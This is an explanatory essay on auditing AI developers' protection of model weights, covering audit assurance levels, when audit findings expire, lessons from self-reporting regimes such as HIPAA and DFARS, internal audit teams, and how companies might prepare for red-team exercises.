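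An AAL-1 auditor who asked about two-person approval would mostly get a written statement and perhaps an interview, which is only slightly better than the questionnaire. At AAL-2, the auditor would also check samples of records and interview staff in several departments, and would probably discover B's emergency override. The auditor could still miss A's forgotten backup, because AAL-2 assumes that the sampled areas are typical. An AAL-3 auditor could examine any system, would watch for changes over several years, and should catch most attempts to hide something, such as a second copy of the weights. AAL-4 uses tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections, and is meant to catch even very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring.

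The seven steps need roughly AAL-2 access, plus the attack exercise. They reduce one weakness of AAL-2, because the coverage check tests whether the sampled areas are typical.

It is debatable whether AAL-2 arrived on time. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is long enough to qualify as AAL-2, but OpenAI's limits on which staff can discuss confidential matters make the pilot's level hard to determine. The main obstacle may have been getting companies to agree to the access, rather than the technical work.

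Brundage and colleagues say that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about whatever is missing, as financial auditors sometimes do. At developer E, the assessor should be much more suspicious if E itself kept the testers out of the data centre than if the cloud provider did. If the provider refused, E may have done all it could.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, and these organisations would gain influence if audits became normal. The paper nevertheless describes what each level would miss. For instance, it says that even AAL-3 wouldn't satisfy a very sceptical reader when the stakes are very high.

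### When a conclusion expires

Suppose D passed its exercise in March. If it moved its weights to a new data centre and replaced the approval software by June, the March result would no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding and to downgrade or withdraw the finding automatically when an assumption stops being true.

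They also want auditors to time their checks according to how quickly things change. A yearly or half-yearly review is enough for things that change slowly, such as who makes safety decisions. A new model or a serious incident should prompt a separate review. Software has to monitor settings continuously, because staff can change them at any time.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks. Findings about access controls, logging and the protection of weights should last longer, and findings about governance longest of all. They put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so an exercise as long as a CBEST test would span two or three releases. Exercises that long are therefore better suited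 to testing the systems that store weights than a particular model's refusals.

For D's two-person approval, the assessor might write that the conclusion expires when any of these things happens:

- D stores weights in a new place or gives a copy to a new partner.
- D changes the approval software, the emergency override or the way the helpdesk resets passwords.
- Somebody gets round the approval, either at D or at another company that uses the same software.
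- Twelve months pass.

D can detect the first two automatically by comparing its storage accounts and settings each night with a saved list. The third depends on companies telling one another about their failures. The twelve-month limit covers anything nobody anticipated.

The hardest part is deciding how big a change has to be to invalidate the conclusion. Financial auditors have conventions for this, but there is no agreed convention for AI yet. If every small software update counted, D would never have a valid conclusion. But if D alone decided which changes were important, it would have a reason to call most of them minor. The assessor should therefore settle which changes count before the exercise, when neither side knows whether the result will be worth keeping.

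### What other industries learned about self-reporting

A government could require AI developers to take some or all of these steps. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how US authorities and industry bodies enforce security rules in other sectors. Its cases show several ways verification can go wrong.

| Rules | Who has to follow them | Main problem with the checks |
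|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Health care providers and insurers | Authorities relied on self-assessments; later audits found widespread non-compliance |
| DFARS clause on cyber security | Defence contractors | Contractors vouched for themselves; audits in 2019 found basic protections missing |
| PCI DSS | Businesses that handle payment cards | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so firms with serious weaknesses got certificates |
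| FedRAMP | Cloud providers for federal agencies | Approval was slow, so some agencies used providers without it |
| CFATS | High-risk chemical plants | The cyber security guidance went more than ten years without an update |

The first two cases are the most useful for AI developers. In both, law or contract required organisations to protect data. The organisations reported that they were doing so, but auditors found that many were not. The defence department now requires many contractors to pass an assessment by an outside firm. Mitch and colleagues conclude that companies are less likely to comply fully without independent checks.

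The payment card case shows that tests, including security scans, can themselves be faulty. If a scanner misses known flaws, an insecure system can pass and be certified, which gives false reassurance. An assessor should sometimes plant a known flaw on a test machine to see whether the scanner finds it.

Checkers also need enough staff. HIPAA applies to more than a million organisations, yet the number of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 and was at one point as low as 60. There are far fewer AI developers, so a small team could get to know each one well.

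The cases are stronger evidence about compliance than about security. An audit that finds a missing control shows that the company's report was wrong, but not that audited companies suffer fewer breaches. Mitch and colleagues couldn't draw firm conclusions about which approach gives the best security, because too little data about security performance is public. They also spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies.

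They sketch three possible sets of rules for AI developers. Under the strictest, which would be compulsory, a government agency would inspect companies that build high-risk models and run its own penetration tests. The other two would apply only to companies that choose to take part, either to sell to the federal government or to join an industry certification scheme. Both would rely on incident reports, vulnerability scans and periodic outside audits. Only the compulsory rules require independent penetration tests as standard, probably because requiring them would deter companies from joining a voluntary scheme.

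### What AI rules cover and what they check

A rule can require a company to describe its security, let somebody audit it, or have somebody test it. Comparisons of AI laws tend to focus on the risks each law covers, so this difference is easy to overlook.

Brundage and colleagues made such a comparison and found that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fully cover information security but only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour by AI systems. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI fully covers all three. On this measure, the protection of model weights looks like the best-regulated part of AI safety. But a law could fully cover information security by making every company publish a description of its security, and the invented developers A to E could all write a good one.

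The EU code requires more than a description of a company's practices. According to Gomez and colleagues, the code's eighth commitment requires a company to decide who is responsible for assessing whether it manages the most serious risks adequately, and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company can choose whether insiders or outsiders do the assessment, and how they organise it. A review of policy documents and a three-month attack exercise could therefore both meet the commitment, although the board would learn very different things from them.

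A regulator could close that gap with a testing scheme modelled on CBEST. The regulator would decide when a company needs a test, accredit the testers, approve the scope and receive the full report. A company could then no longer satisfy the rule with a document about its own controls.

### An audit team inside the company

Someone else has to keep the inventory up to date between outside assessors' visits. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that an internal audit team should do this sort of work. The team works for the company but is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Most listed companies already have one as part of their risk management.

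The usual arrangement is the Three Lines Model. For two-person approval, the first line would be the engineers who copy weights and approve copies. The second would be the security team, which helps and challenges them. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both. It can also give whistleblowers a contact who doesn't report to the managers they are complaining about.

Schuett cites research that links internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, and one study that found internal audits of IT can improve information security. This evidence is encouraging, but most of it is correlational and comes from other industries. Well-run companies there may be more likely to have good auditors, which could explain the link. Schuett also points out that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can gain control of it, and that it depends on people who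 can recognise bad practices.

Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the team. Employees can see the most sensitive information with the least risk of a leak, but outsiders may not trust their conclusions. An outside firm is more credible, but the developer has to share more secrets outside the company. In the third option, a senior employee runs the audits and brings in specialists for particular jobs. This is probably the best choice for auditing how a developer protects its model weights, because the employee can check the storage logs and the specialists don't need to see them.

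Brundage and colleagues think internal audit alone is too close to the company to reassure people outside it, which is a good reason to divide the seven steps between insiders and outsiders. Internal audit could update the inventory, check coverage and review the approval records every quarter. Outside testers could attack the controls once a year, and an outside assessor could repeat a few of the internal checks to see whether the results match.

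The exercise would also show how good the internal audit team is. If the testers get in by a route that the team had already reported to the board, the auditors found the problem but managers failed to fix it. If the route is new to everyone, the auditors need to find out why they missed it. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023) similarly encourages financial firms to use its published findings to inform the work of their own audit teams.

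### Cost, secrecy and independence

Brundage and colleagues estimate that five AAL-2 audits would cost at least $5 million. That is about 6 percent of the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4, an old and comparatively cheap model, so money shouldn't be a serious obstacle for the largest developers. Skilled people are harder to find. The engineers who can explain how a company stores its weights also have to fix the problems, and time spent with an assessor takes them away from that work.

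A stronger objection is that the assessment itself creates a security risk. An assessor who has followed all seven steps has a list of the company's most valuable files, the routes to them and the controls that don't work. Stealing that list would save a spy the work of compiling one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that assessors work on company premises or on monitored devices, and that different auditors examine different parts of a company so that nobody has the full picture. But splitting the work makes some attacks harder to foresee, because an attack often combines small weaknesses from several places. One person on the assessment team should probably see everything, and that person's notes should stay in the building.

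An audit firm that worked only for AI developers would struggle to stay independent because it would have so few customers. In other industries, an audit firm's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. If its clients were equally large, the firm would need at least seven to stay under 15 percent and at least ten to stay within 10 percent, but the Future of Life Institute's index covers only nine companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of work. They would prefer to stop companies from paying their own auditors, and wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

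Under CBEST, the firm chooses and pays its testers. To limit the risks this creates, the regulators accept only accredited testers, strongly encourage firms to change testers between exercises, and question firms that don't. Changing testers also helps because a new team will try things that the last one didn't think of.

### Preparing for the test

A company that expects an exercise will prepare for it, and an assessor should want some of that preparation. If C hears that testers often phone helpdesks and makes its helpdesk check every caller from then on, its weights will be safer. Only warning the helpdesk to be careful during the six weeks of the exercise would improve C's result, but the weights would soon be as exposed as before.

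The second kind of preparation can remove most of the information a pass provides. In the invented example, a faulty control passed 30 percent of the time, and a pass raised the assessor's probability from 54 to 78 percent. If preparation lets a faulty control pass 80 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability only to 57 percent. A fail would also be less informative, lowering the probability to 37 percent instead of 15.

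The simplest way to keep staff from preparing for a test is not to tell them about it. Under CBEST, a bank can keep a test secret from nearly all its staff for months, and an AI company with a few thousand employees should be able to do the same. The assessor can also vary the scenario, so that rehearsing last year's attack doesn't help, and write down before the exercise what will count as a pass. For tests of a model's safeguards, Brundage and colleagues add that the developer shouldn't be able to watch the tests, keep the questions or train on them.

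These precautions won't prevent all preparation for the exercise. An assessor can check for it by repeating a small part of the exercise without notice a few months later. Three phone calls to C's helpdesk would take a morning, and if the helpdesk gave out a new password on any of them, C's earlier pass would no longer be valid.
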